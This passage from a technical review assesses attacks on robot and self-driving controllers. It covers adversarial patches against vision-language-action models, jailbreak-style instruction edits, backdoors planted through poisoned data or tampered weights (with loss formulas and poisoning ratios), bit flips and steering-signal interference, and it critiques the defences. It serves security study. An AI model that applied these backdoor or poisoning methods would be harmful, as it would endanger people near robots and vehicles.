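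Wang and colleagues don't give a failure rate without a patch, and borrowing one from another study is risky. With 10 images, one older attack they used for comparison produced a failure rate of only 12.0% on the Long tasks, but Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 48.1% of Long tasks with no patch. The two groups must have counted or selected runs differently, so we can't tell exactly how many failures the new attack added.

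The direction of movement is better evidence of disruption. In the first frame after the patch appeared, the arm's intended direction on the Long tasks typically changed by 30° to 60°. But calculating a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics card, and printing and placing it would take longer, so the attack is most practical if the robot pauses or repeats the same task.

### Choosing the robot's action

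Han and colleagues' attack, DURA, tries to make the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still or moving forward, using a patch that looks like an ordinary picture. An image generator redraws a harmless picture in small steps, while the attack steers each step towards a pattern that produces the chosen action. The attack also ties the result to the original picture to limit how strange the patch can look.

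The white-box version of DURA uses the model's gradients. The black-box version shows the model many random variations of the patch, observes the predicted actions, and adjusts the patch towards the variations that bring those actions closest to the target.

Without a patch, OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of runs. A harmless picture in view reduced this to 60.5%, the black-box patch to 14.0% and the white-box patch to zero. For π0-FAST, a version of π0 that represents its actions as tokens, success fell from 85.5% without a patch to 79.2% with a harmless picture and zero with either version of the attack. The black-box attacker used the outputs of the model under attack, so these results also do not show that a patch made for one model works on another.

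The default black-box attack used 204,800 queries to make one patch, which would take more than 11 hours on a robot that answered five queries a second. That is feasible for somebody who owns an identical robot, but not for a visitor standing beside the target. Using a sixteenth of the queries reduced the robot's failure rate in one test from 100% to 49%.

Precision on OpenVLA rose from 25.0% of steps without a patch to 67.3% with the black-box patch and 82.0% with the white-box patch, which is direct evidence that the patches give some control over the robot's actions. The black-box figure is well below the 86.0% of runs that failed, so the failure rate alone overstates that control.

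Han and colleagues conclude that the arm froze because of the optimised pattern, not just because a patch was present. Their precision figures cannot establish this, because the comparison run had no patch, and any unfamiliar object might confuse the robot and make it stop moving. Measuring precision with the harmless picture would show whether the pattern was responsible.

### Choosing the object

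*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that targets a chosen object instead of a chosen action. The Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) uses the same pattern for every task, and the attacker places it beneath the object they want the robot to mishandle.

The researchers made the pattern with white-box access to FastWAM, a world action model. One version of the attack maximises 1 − cos(h, h′), where h is the set of internal values from which FastWAM calculates its movements and h′ is the same set with the patch present. This objective does not specify a wrong movement. The researchers then tested the pattern on two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, without using those models' parameters or responses.

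The patch was simulated as part of the scene, which is more realistic than pasting a square into an image because it appeared in perspective in both camera views and other objects could cover it. The table gives success rates for the version of the attack described above.

| Model | No patch | Random patch under the object | OAPA patch in the centre of the table | OAPA patch under the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
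| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 78.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 81.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.8% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 78.0% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 50.5% | 26.0% |

Placement matters a great deal, as random noise beneath the object disrupted FastWAM more than the optimised pattern did in the centre of the table. In the last column, the attacker has both the location and the pattern, and neither alone explains the results.

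OAPA's success against π0 and Lu and colleagues' weak result came from tests under different conditions, so they may not conflict. When Liu and colleagues remade Lu and colleagues' patch using FastWAM and placed it beneath the object the robot had to pick up, it reduced π0's success rate to 49.0%. The change of substitute model may have helped, but much of the improvement probably came from moving the patch from the edge of the image.

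To test whether an attacker could choose which object to disrupt, the researchers used six tasks that involved moving two objects and put the patch beneath the second one. Across the five models, only 7 of 300 runs succeeded. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had completed its work with the first object. This is good evidence that the disruption was local for most models, but in π0's failed runs the robot completed its work with the first object only 69.5% of the time.

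A stronger test would also put the patch beneath the first object and check whether the robot still handled the second. Without that comparison, some of the pattern could come from a general tendency to fail late in a task. Even a perfect result would show only that an attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles, not how the arm moves.

### Printed patches and real arms

Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues use "physical" to describe results for patches made with a model trained on real-world recordings, although they scored those patches in the LIBERO simulator. In this setting, the transfer patch left OpenVLA-OFT with a success rate of 40.3% or 61.5%, depending on how that model had been trained.

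Wang and colleagues report the clearest results for a real arm. They placed a printed patch in the workspace of an arm controlled by OpenVLA and ran two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. They did not test a harmless patch of the same size, which is an important omission because random noise lowered OpenVLA's success by 21 points in Xu and colleagues' simulations. A harmless patch probably wouldn't account for the whole effect, since the printed patch lowered success by 50 to 60 points.

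Han and colleagues tested DURA on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This repetition makes a random fault an unlikely explanation. But the demonstration gives no success rate, and an ordinary printed picture might also have stopped the arm.

The other evidence is more limited. Lu and colleagues' patch made a real robot fail three tasks in three attempts each, and Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches disrupted manipulation. Lu and colleagues also suggest that real robots may resist a patch better than simulated ones because software that smooths the arm's path can reduce the effect of some wrong commands. Smoothing would help less against a printed patch, which stays in view, than against a brief error.

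### Hostile and mistaken instructions

All these patches leave the instruction unchanged. An attacker who can change the instruction may not need to deceive the camera at all.

Driving networks already had a simple form of this weakness. The network that Boloor and colleagues attacked followed its navigation command and could not detect a false one. But it accepted only a few commands, while a VLA accepts almost any sentence.

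Researchers have since attacked VLAs through text. Wang and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues (2025) that adapted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions, to make a robot perform targeted actions. Han and colleagues describe SABER (2026), in which an AI agent makes limited edits to an instruction without access to the VLA's parameters. Such small edits might pass as typing errors, whereas a nonsensical string of characters would look suspicious to anyone who read it.

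The three outcomes look different when the attack comes through language. If an attacker changes "put the bottle in the pot" to "put the bottle in the bowl", the robot may complete the altered task. The user's task has then failed and the attacker's chosen action has succeeded, but each movement is correct for the instruction the robot received. A failure rate measured against the original instruction would count this the same as an arm that froze.

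A mistake can have the same result as an attack. A user may name the wrong bowl, or speech-recognition software may incorrectly transcribe the name of the right one. Training by imitation does little to teach a vision-language-action (VLA) model to reject instructions, because the recordings usually show a person carrying out the given instruction.

The more a model relies on language, the more a false instruction can change what the robot does. Xu and colleagues note that some VLAs have a limited ability to connect words with images. A model that mostly repeats the actions it learned for a familiar scene would be harder to redirect with text, but also more likely to ignore a correct instruction, including one to stop.

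## Poisoned training data and tampered model weights

The attacks described so far target a car or robot while it is running. An attacker can also tamper earlier with the recordings a controller learns from or the weights a developer downloads. A reviewer can read a pipeline's planning code but can't read an end-to-end controller's rules in the same way, because they exist only in parameters fitted to demonstrations or rewards.

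Few developers produce all this material themselves. Robot builders often take a public base model and fine-tune it, training it further on recordings of their own task. Some of those recordings come from strangers. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, report that the community collection for the LeRobot software has 481 datasets and 22,900 recorded episodes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, point out that an outside company, Scale AI, is credited with labelling the nuScenes and PandaSet driving datasets. Even in a modular pipeline, an attacker can plant a backdoor in the prediction stage alone, as *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes.

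### What tampering can achieve

Poisoning means altering the training data. The crudest poisoning attack makes a controller bad at everything, which Demontis and colleagues class as an attack on availability. Scattering wrong steering angles through driving recordings might do this, but the developer would probably notice in the first test drive. A backdoor is harder to notice because it stays dormant until its trigger appears. An attacker can also change the weights after training, either to ruin the controller or to add a backdoor.

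To plant a backdoor during training, the attacker looks for parameters θ that minimise

E[ℓ(f_θ(x), a\*)] + λ·E[ℓ(f_θ(T(x)), a†)].

Here f_θ is the controller, x is a clean input and a\* is the correct action. T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, a† is the attacker's chosen action, ℓ measures the error and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the controller to take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail can instead reward any large departure from normal behaviour on triggered inputs.

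### A backdoor planted by the trainer

*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack intended only to make a vision-language-action (VLA) model fail. The attacker trains the model for a customer, and so controls the loss function and the training procedure.

The first stage changes the model's perception module. The attacker keeps a frozen copy, f_ref, of the original and minimises

(1/N)·Σ‖f_θ(x_i) − f_ref(x_i)‖² − α·(1/N)·Σ‖f_θ(T(x_i)) − f_θ(x_i)‖².

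Clean images therefore keep almost the same internal features as before, while images with the trigger get very different ones. The cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. The part that produces movements is never trained on the triggered features, so it responds to them erratically. The paper doesn't report what share of the data was poisoned, since the attack works mainly through the loss function.

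The tests used OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator. With a small block of pixels as the trigger, the backdoored model succeeded in 95.0% to 96.7% of clean runs, depending on the set of tasks, and in none of the triggered runs. The untampered model succeeded in 95.0% to 98.3% of clean runs. When the trigger was a red mug or a red stick, the backdoored model succeeded in 0% to 5% of triggered runs.

*BadVLA* reports an average "attack success rate" of 98.3% for the pixel block. The formula, capped at 100%, is

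(1 − S_trigger/S⁰_trigger) · (S_clean/S⁰_clean),

where S is the backdoored model's success rate and S⁰ the untampered model's. A high value means that the trigger makes the robot fail and that clean performance has survived, not that the robot did what the attacker chose.

Backdoors can also make a robot perform an action the attacker has chosen. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a run-time detector for triggers, shows a real robot with a backdoor called GoBA. When told to put a carrot in a pot, the robot normally did so, but when an eggplant was in view, it picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. This is a single demonstration with no success rate, but the outcome is more worrying than an arm missing its target.

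### Whether fine-tuning removes it

Evidence conflicts on whether fine-tuning on clean data overwrites a backdoor. *BadVLA* reports attack success rates of 71.2% to 100% after further training on new sets of tasks. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the same attack's success rate fell to an average of 31.7% on OpenVLA in LIBERO. They object that the original method assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. In their test, the attacker tampers with a base model before release and has no influence afterward. Their lower figure is therefore the better guide for someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it themselves.

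Zhou and colleagues designed a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. They measured how much the weights in each part of the model changed during fine-tuning on several tasks. The vision encoder, projector and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle joint positions and produce movements. Their method, INFUSE, trains the backdoor into the stable parts and freezes the others.

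After fine-tuning on clean data, the INFUSE backdoor had an attack success rate of 95.3%. The tampered model succeeded in 95.0% of clean runs, compared with 96.4% for an untampered model. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 42.2% for a backdoor spread over all parameters and 10.8% for one confined to the parts of the model that change most. Fine-tuning evidently removes a backdoor only where it changes the weights enough.

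The results on a real arm are less clear. A blue mug in view reduced the tampered model's average success rate from 28.3% to 5.3%, but even the untampered model succeeded only 29.3% of the time, which makes the arm a poor test of sabotage. The attack is also hard to set up, because the attacker has to publish a base model that others adopt or break into the account of someone who does. However, one success could affect many robots.

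### Three bad recordings

An ordinary contributor to a shared dataset has far less access. Bühler and Schutera tested an attack by such a contributor on a low-cost physical robot arm controlled by smolVLA, a small open-source vision-language-action model. The arm's task was to place a Lego brick on a black square. They added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones, making up about 1% of the data. In each poisoned episode, a trigger word preceded the instruction and the recorded action was the same fixed pose.

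The resulting model succeeded in about half of its runs without the trigger word and in none of 90 runs with it. The word caused failures at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction, although the poisoned episodes had it only at the beginning. With a single poisoned episode, the model succeeded in 6.7% of runs with the trigger word. The drop from 50% overstates that episode's effect, because even the unpoisoned model succeeded in only 27.8% of runs with the trigger word.

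This is good evidence that simple data poisoning can work, and it qualifies a negative result in *BadVLA*, where a simple poisoning method left the robot unable to do anything, with or without the trigger. That method paired the trigger with random actions, so the model had no consistent response to learn.

The smolVLA test covered one task and one trigger word. The attacker would also have to get the trigger word into a later instruction, and somebody who can do that may be able to change the instruction itself. The backdoor still helps the attacker because the rest of the instruction can remain a harmless request. At the same poisoning ratio, poisoning the whole LeRobot collection would take about 230 episodes, but Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the number needed grows with the size of the dataset.

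An attack that poisons only a small share of the data can still require extensive access. The attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) needs only 1% of the data to be poisoned, but the attacker also runs the fine-tuning, computing separate updates for clean and poisoned examples and later merging them. *State Backdoor* (2026) assumes an attacker with less access, who can alter the fine-tuning data without knowing the model and later triggers the backdoor through the arm's starting pose. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses the same kind of trigger but feeds the altered pose to the model at every step, regardless of the arm's actual position, so an attacker would also have to falsify the joint readings.

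### A driving agent triggered by other cars

Chen and colleagues used traffic as the trigger. In one version, the victim's car suddenly turns left when two cars pass it at the same moment. They tested the attack in the MetaDrive simulator, with the agent driving in a closed loop. The agent received prepared features such as its heading, speed and lidar-based information about its surroundings, so it was only loosely "end-to-end".

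To produce the trigger, the researchers let simulated cars drive by simple rules and scored each drive against a temporal-logic formula, which states where each car must be and when. They kept the drives that satisfied the formula, replaced the victim's recorded actions with the left turn and altered the rewards. These drives made up 10% of the data. They also added an equal number of near misses, such as a single car passing, and left the correct actions in place. Adding the near misses reduced the agent's failures on easy drives that merely resembled the trigger from all of them to none.

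The table shows the share of drives in which the car failed to reach its destination safely. Behaviour cloning is a form of imitation learning, while BCQ and COptiDICE apply reinforcement learning to recorded data.

| Learning method and task | Clean agent | Poisoned agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, easy | 21% | 33% | 90% |
| BCQ, easy | 0% | 0% | 69% |
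| COptiDICE, easy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, hard | 25% | 35% | 31% |
| BCQ, hard | 0% | 37% | 78% |
| COptiDICE, hard | 18% | 33% | 100% |

On the easy task, the poisoned COptiDICE agent earned an average reward of 368 without the trigger and 8 with it, compared with 388 for the clean agent. On the hard task, poisoning raised BCQ's failure rate from zero to 37% even without the trigger, which weakens the claim that the backdoor is stealthy. Behaviour cloning on the hard task failed no more often with the trigger than without it. Most driving networks learn by imitation, so this result matters more for them than the attack's perfect scores against COptiDICE. The main experiments did not test whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

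Chen and colleagues assume the attacker is a malicious labelling contractor who does not know the training algorithm. Developers often outsource labelling, but this attacker needs more access than a contractor usually has, because a firm that labels other road users would not normally write the car's own steering commands or rewards.

### Changes to finished weights

An attacker who changes weights after training needs no access to the training data. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies weights stored as 8-bit integers between −128 and 127. Flipping the top bit of an integer changes it by 128. The paper's white-box method calculates how much each possible flip would change the robot's action and picks the most damaging flips.

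Flipping three chosen bits in OpenVLA's weights reduced its success on one set of simulated tasks from 88% to zero, while flipping 300 random bits left it at 80%. Models such as π0, which build up a movement over several steps, needed about 100 to 300 chosen bit flips. On a real arm, the untampered model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, but after 100 bit flips it succeeded in none of 20.

The researchers made these changes in software. A remote attacker might use Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours, but would need to run a program on the computer that holds the model. Gao and colleagues cite a demonstration that flipped eight bits in a graphics card's memory, though the bits an attacker can reach depend on the device. Three flips are therefore conceivable, but nobody has shown that an attacker can flip 100 chosen bits this way.

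*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 68 bit flips to plant a backdoor rather than simply break the robot. Sixty make one internal channel respond to a chosen object, and eight amplify that response until it disrupts the robot's movement. In simulation, the attack success rate was 90.2% to 100%, and the robot's task success rate without the trigger object fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. An attacker could also make the same changes by editing the stored weights file, which is more plausible than causing memory faults.

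### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

Developers usually judge a controller by its average performance on test cases. If a share p of those cases contains the trigger, the measured success rate is

S = (1 − p)·S_clean + p·S_trigger.

If a backdoored controller succeeds in 95% of clean tests and in none where the trigger appears, and the trigger appears in one test out of a thousand, its overall success rate is 94.9%. If the trigger never appears, the backdoor does not affect the result. In Bühler and Schutera's test, the poisoned and unpoisoned models had about the same error on 80 held-out clean episodes.

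Testing on a held-out part of a poisoned dataset can make a backdoored model look accurate. Any triggered examples in that part have the attacker's actions labeled as correct, so the model scores well by producing them.

Objects that resemble a backdoor's trigger can also activate it, which gives testers some chance of finding it. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the tampered model's trigger was a red mug, but an orange mug also cut the success rate to between 65% and 83%. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes a poisoned driving model that predicts how a scene will develop and removes a delivery rider in a yellow helmet from its prediction. The trigger affected the final driving output in 86.2% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. A developer who varied ordinary objects and investigated unexplained failures might come across such a lookalike, but there are so many possible triggers that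 this would depend on luck.

### Provenance, signatures and filtering

A provenance record lists who recorded, labelled and changed each dataset or model. Bühler and Schutera want open-source robotics to prioritise such records, and Hatami and colleagues include provenance in their proposed defences for cyber-physical systems. Developers can use a record to exclude unknown contributors and, after discovering a backdoor, to find everything else from the same source. But a record does not show whether a contribution is harmless, and in the driving study it would correctly list the malicious contractor as the firm that labelled the data.

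A digital signature on a weights file shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. Checking the signature would detect a file that an attacker had replaced on a download site, but not BadVLA or INFUSE, where the weights are already poisoned when the supplier signs them. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, observe that users cannot audit the process that produced their model, so even with a valid signature they still have to trust the supplier.

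A signature check when the model loads also misses later changes in memory. Error-correcting memory, trusted hardware and repeated checks of the running weights can help. Checking all the weights continuously may take too much computing power, but Gao and colleagues found that the most damaging bits lay in a few layers. In one type of model, protecting 3.1% of the weights kept the success rate at 60%, even when the attacker chose 100 bit flips from the remaining weights.

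Data filtering works best against crude poisoning. The three bad Lego episodes each repeated one still image and one pose, so a simple check for frozen recordings would probably have caught them. Poisoned driving data is harder to distinguish from recordings of bad driving. When Chen and colleagues smoothed the recorded paths before training, the failure rate under a sudden-braking trigger fell from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but the left-turn backdoor still caused failure every time. Training with DP-SGD, which limits the influence of unusual examples, prevented neither attack.

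A user who receives a finished model can't filter the training data, which stayed with the supplier, and can only try to clean the weights. Zhou and colleagues reset up to a fifth of the model's modules, but this lowered INFUSE's attack success rate only from 95.3% to 90.4%. *TMT* reports preliminary tests of another cleaning method, after which three backdoored models had clean success rates of 91.8% to 94.6%, so models can at least remain usable after cleaning.

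## How modular, hybrid and end-to-end designs compare under attack

Researchers have rarely tested the same attack on two kinds of controller. Sahu and colleagues note that most earlier work studies one module in isolation and leaves out the effect on driving. The few direct comparisons also tend to change several things at once, so a difference in results may come from the network, its inputs, or the software between the network and the wheels.

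### Interference with the steering command

An action-space attack alters the command on its way to the actuator but not the sensor input. The controller still receives correct data and can steer against the disturbance, so the attack tests how well the controller recovers from an error it did not cause.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, tried this on two driving agents in the CARLA simulator. (Yuting Wu is not the Wu who led the work on TCP.) The car had a target speed of 16 m/s and had to overtake six vehicles driving at 6 m/s on a freeway, within 180 steps of 0.1 seconds. The attacker wanted the car to hit one of them sideways while changing lanes or overtaking.

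The modular agent was CARLA's built-in Autopilot, which plans a path from map information and follows it with PID controllers. The end-to-end agent was a network trained by reinforcement learning. It received a wide view of the road in three successive frames and output changes to the steering and throttle. It was rewarded for following a path produced by the modular agent's planner, keeping up its speed and avoiding collisions. Neither agent had a collision when there was no attack.

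The attack program was also trained by reinforcement learning, using a copy of the victim agent in the simulator. Yuting Wu and colleagues correctly call this a black-box attack, because the attacker does not know the agent's parameters and cannot read its sensors. However, the attacker still has valuable access because it can crash the copy repeatedly.

To cause a side collision, the attack program has to detect when another vehicle is alongside. One version used its own camera on the car's roof. The other used only a motion sensor, which an attacker could hide inside the car. Motion readings contain little information about where other vehicles are, so the second version learned by copying the camera-guided version's disturbances.

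At the full steering budget, the camera-guided attack cut the end-to-end agent's driving reward by 84%, and the car almost always hit the first vehicle it tried to pass. The motion-sensor version was slightly less effective and its results varied more. Both versions relied on the simulator, however, which labelled every pixel in the attacker's camera images with a category such as "road" or "vehicle"; the motion-sensor version learned from the results. A real attacker would need recognition software that works on ordinary images.

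A real attacker would also need access to the steering signal, either by sending false messages on the car's internal network or by causing electromagnetic interference in the wiring. Yuting Wu and colleagues suggest that someone could install the equipment during maintenance. They did not test any of this on a vehicle.

### The steering budget

The attacker could add to the agent's steering adjustment but could not replace it. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, a later paper from the same group, give the steering command at step t as

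a_t = (1 − η)·(u_t + δ_t) + η·a_{t−1}, with |δ_t| ≤ ε.

Here u_t is the agent's own adjustment, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), δ_t is the disturbance, and ε is the attacker's budget. The retention factor η sets how much of the previous command carries over. It was 0.9 for steering, so a new adjustment had a weight of 0.1.

This smoothing delays the attack. If the attacker adds a constant bias of size e and the agent does not correct it, the bias contributes

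e·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

to the command after n steps. That is 0.1e after one step, 0.41e after five and 0.65e after ten, which is one second of driving. A disturbance that flips between +e and −e at every step never contributes more than 0.1e and soon settles at about 0.05e. The attacker therefore has to choose a direction and keep to it. This fits the 2025 paper's report that the trained attacker did much better than simple ones that added random disturbances.

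Smoothing delays the correction too. Suppose the agent counters the bias with an equal and opposite adjustment, but starts half a second late. After one second, 0.24e of the bias remains in the command, and the car has already turned towards its neighbour. Both agents had this smoothing, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

A controller can eventually cancel any constant bias smaller than 1, because it can adjust by up to 1 in the other direction. An attacker with a budget of 1 can match the controller's full adjustment. But a car moving into the next lane may hit something within a second, so an attack can succeed with a much smaller budget.

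Even the smaller budgets, though small compared with the car's full steering range, are large for freeway driving. The 2023 paper gives the maximum steering angle as 70°. If that scale and a retention of 0.9 both applied, an uncorrected bias of 0.1 would turn the front wheels by 4.6° after one second. For a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase at 16 m/s, that angle would require a sideways acceleration of about 7 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

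### Small and large disturbances

To compare the two agents, Yuting Wu and colleagues ran the camera-guided attack ten times at each budget from 0 to 1.2, in increments of 0.1. They measured how far the car left its planned path and the average disturbance the attack added per step, which they call the attack effort.

Attacks usually caused side collisions once effort reached about 0.6 against the modular agent and 0.5 against the end-to-end agent. Successful attacks took an average of 1.14 seconds against the modular agent and 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end agent. At low effort, the modular agent also stayed closer to its path than the end-to-end agent did. The paper concludes that the modular agent is more resilient.

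These tests show a real but small difference. A gap of 0.1 in the threshold is one step on the budget scale, and 0.27 seconds is less than three simulation steps. The extra time would not help a human driver much, because both averages are below 1.25 seconds, the fastest reaction time in the driver study the paper cites.

*Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2023), a two-page summary of the same work, attributes the modular agent's advantage to its PID controller, which reacts immediately when the car departs from the plan. The end-to-end agent learned from a reward that added several goals together, so it tended to give up some precision for speed.

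The 2025 paper used the same freeway task but raised the limit to 250 steps and added a third agent. This "feature-fused" agent is also a network trained by reinforcement learning, but it receives eight numbers from the modular agent's planning software instead of images. Three of them are the error terms a PID controller would use to correct the car's heading. The table summarises the agents' behaviour.

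| Agent | Input to the part that steers | Small disturbance | Large disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Planned path and the car's own motion | Precise and steady | Highly susceptible |
| End-to-end | Labelled images | Less precise, as it is without an attack | More resilient |
| Feature-fused | Eight numbers, including the heading error | Stable | Degrades sharply beyond a threshold |

The papers agree about small disturbances. Their apparent conflict over large ones comes partly from what each paper measured. The 2023 ranking relied on accuracy at low attack effort and on how much effort it took to make collisions common. The 2025 paper mainly measured deviation from the path and looked at small and large attack budgets separately. An agent that withstands slightly stronger attacks than another can still deviate further from the path once it fails.

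PID control would produce that pattern. Under a small constant bias, the car settles slightly off its path. Under a larger one, the controller reaches its limit or the car reaches the next lane before the car can settle. Beyond that point, the deviation grows quickly.

It is less clear why the end-to-end agent copes better with strong disturbances. Yuting Wu and colleagues say that policies trained with reinforcement learning adapt to them more effectively, but that mostly restates the result. Practice may be the reason, since an agent that learns by trying random actions often leaves the intended path during training and earns more reward if it recovers. Nobody designed the PID gains for such situations. The experiments did not test this explanation, and the feature-fused agent is evidence against it, because that agent learned by the same method and still failed sharply.

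The feature-fused agent steers with a neural network, yet it was as steady as the modular agent under small disturbances. Precise steering in these tests therefore seems to depend more on receiving the heading error as an input than on using a hand-written formula. The end-to-end agent never received the planned path. It learned from its reward to drive roughly where the planner would have driven, so some deviation from that path is expected even without an attack. Distance to the nearest vehicle would be a fairer measure of its safety.

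### Control without perception

The freeway results provide little evidence of how well either design perceives the road. The end-to-end agent received segmented images, in which the simulator had already labelled each pixel with the type of object it showed. Shadows, glare and unfamiliar vehicles, which can cause errors in a real camera network, therefore could not make the agent misidentify an object.

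The modular agent probably had even better information. Neither paper describes a perception stage for it, and the 2023 paper calls its planners a "privileged" agent, a common term for software that can read a simulator's internal data. Autopilot almost certainly took the positions of the other vehicles directly from CARLA. If so, the comparison is between two ways of controlling a car whose surroundings are already known.

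That is a reasonable way to study an attack on the steering command. But the result does not apply to a patch or a false laser return, where a modular car's own detector might fail first. It also does not cover other roads, since the 2025 paper notes that all three agents may drive worse outside the freeway task they were trained or tuned for. The paper found that the two kinds of control have complementary strengths, so it proposes a path correction system that combines them.

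### Patches against three leaderboard agents

Wong and colleagues attacked the camera input instead and left the driving agents' code unchanged. They chose three CARLA leaderboard agents that use cameras but not lidar. Rails outputs commands directly, NEAT outputs waypoints, and TCP outputs both. The attacker had white-box access to only the image network.

For each attack, the researchers drove the agent through the chosen location several times and recorded its camera images. They then calculated how a patch at a fixed place would appear in each image, allowing for perspective, blur and small changes in colour. They adjusted the patch's pattern to change the network's output, then put the finished patch into the simulator and had the agent drive past it.

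One goal was to stop the car. For a network that outputs commands, the attacker minimises 1 − b, where b is the brake output between 0 and 1. For a network that outputs waypoints (x_i, y_i), measured from the car, the attacker minimises

Σ_i ‖(x_i, y_i)‖².

This moves the waypoints closer to the car, which lowers its target speed. The other goal was to steer the car out of its lane, so the attacker minimised the difference between the network's output and a chosen speed and steering angle.

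The stopping patches worked against all three agents on a straight road. In the TCP test, neither a patch of random noise nor a patch optimised without the allowance for colour and lighting stopped the car. Three repeats gave the same result, so the optimised pattern was responsible for the stopping.

The steering patches were tested only on TCP and NEAT. The attacker wanted the car to enter the opposite lane on the straight road and to miss the turn on a right-hand bend. The patches changed the aim angle, the direction in which the predicted waypoints lead, but the steering command stayed close to normal and the car stayed in its lane.

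To find out what had protected the agents, Wong and colleagues switched off the hand-written rules. They also ran tests in which they replaced the network's aim angle with a constant left turn instead of using a patch. The table shows whether each agent stayed in its lane.

| Test | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Steering patch, rules on | Stayed | Stayed |
| Steering patch, rules off | Left its lane | Stayed |
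| Constant left turn, rules on | Stayed | Stayed |
| Constant left turn, rules off | Left its lane | Left its lane |

The rules clearly protected TCP. For NEAT, Wong and colleagues suspect that the PID controller resisted the patch once the rules were off. The last row of the table limits that explanation, because the same controller followed a constant wrong direction. The patch only weakened the right turn in NEAT's output, and this error was probably too small or too brief to move the car far. A PID controller that averages over recent errors can reduce the effect of a short one.

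### What the rules can and cannot stop

The rule that protected TCP and NEAT compares the network's direction with the direction of the next point on the satellite-positioning route. In simplified form, the car aims at

φ = φ_net if |φ_net − φ_route| ≤ τ, and φ = φ_route otherwise.

The threshold τ differs between agents, and the real rules also depend on distances. A patch that turns φ_net too far to the left triggers the rule, and the car then ignores the network's direction. Wong and colleagues calculate that this makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rule alone may not prevent them elsewhere.

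The attacker in this study did not optimise the patch against the rule. Someone who knew τ could aim for an error just below it. If τ were 0.1 radians, the car could head almost 0.1 radians away from its route point without triggering the rule, drifting about a metre sideways for every ten metres it drives. The patch would still have to produce such an exact error from every distance, and Wong and colleagues' patches were not that precise. Their result is good evidence that the rule works against an attacker who knows only the network, but only weak evidence that it would work against one who has read the agent's source code.

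The rule also relies on satellite positioning, which the study's attacker could not falsify, though a real one might. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar rules caused driving errors without an attacker.

None of these rules protected the agents from a patch that made them stop. A route point shows where the car should go but not whether the road ahead is clear, so it is no basis for overruling a stop. Feedback through the road scene also helps the attacker here, because a car that stops in front of a patch keeps it in view, whereas a car that begins to swerve may soon lose sight of it. TransFuser's rule for restarting a stationary car might limit such an attack, but TransFuser was not among the agents tested.

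The study was also limited to two locations in one simulated town. It switched off the simulator's lighting effects for the patches because sunlight had bleached their colours. This made the attacker's task easier, so the success of the stopping patches may be hard to repeat on a real road. The failure of the steering patches is slightly more convincing because they had the same advantage.

A more serious gap is that the steering test did not include Rails, the only one of the three agents whose network outputs only commands. The study therefore shows that rules protected two agents that use waypoints, but not how a network without waypoints would have performed.

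### A pipeline with a learned steering module

A modular design can also be weak at its final stage. In *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo master's thesis that has not been peer reviewed, Dinashi (2026) studied a lane-keeping agent in CARLA with two learned modules. The first finds the lane and marks it in a mask. The second predicts the steering angle from both the camera image and the mask.

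Dinashi added digital noise at different points in this pipeline, with white-box access and a limit on how far each value could change. It measured how often and how quickly the car failed. Noise aimed at the steering module soon made the car fail, while the lane detector required considerably stronger noise for a similar effect. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the predicted steering angle.

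The structure of the pipeline explains much of this. Let x be the camera image, m = h(x) the lane mask and s = g(x, m) the steering angle. A small change in the image affects the steering by two routes:

ds/dx = ∂g/∂x + (∂g/∂m)·(dh/dx).

The first term represents the direct route from the image to the steering module, and the second represents the route through the lane detector. If an attacker alters only the image that the detector receives, the steering module still has a clean copy and can partly compensate for a bad mask. If the attacker alters the steering module's copy, no later component can correct the steering angle.

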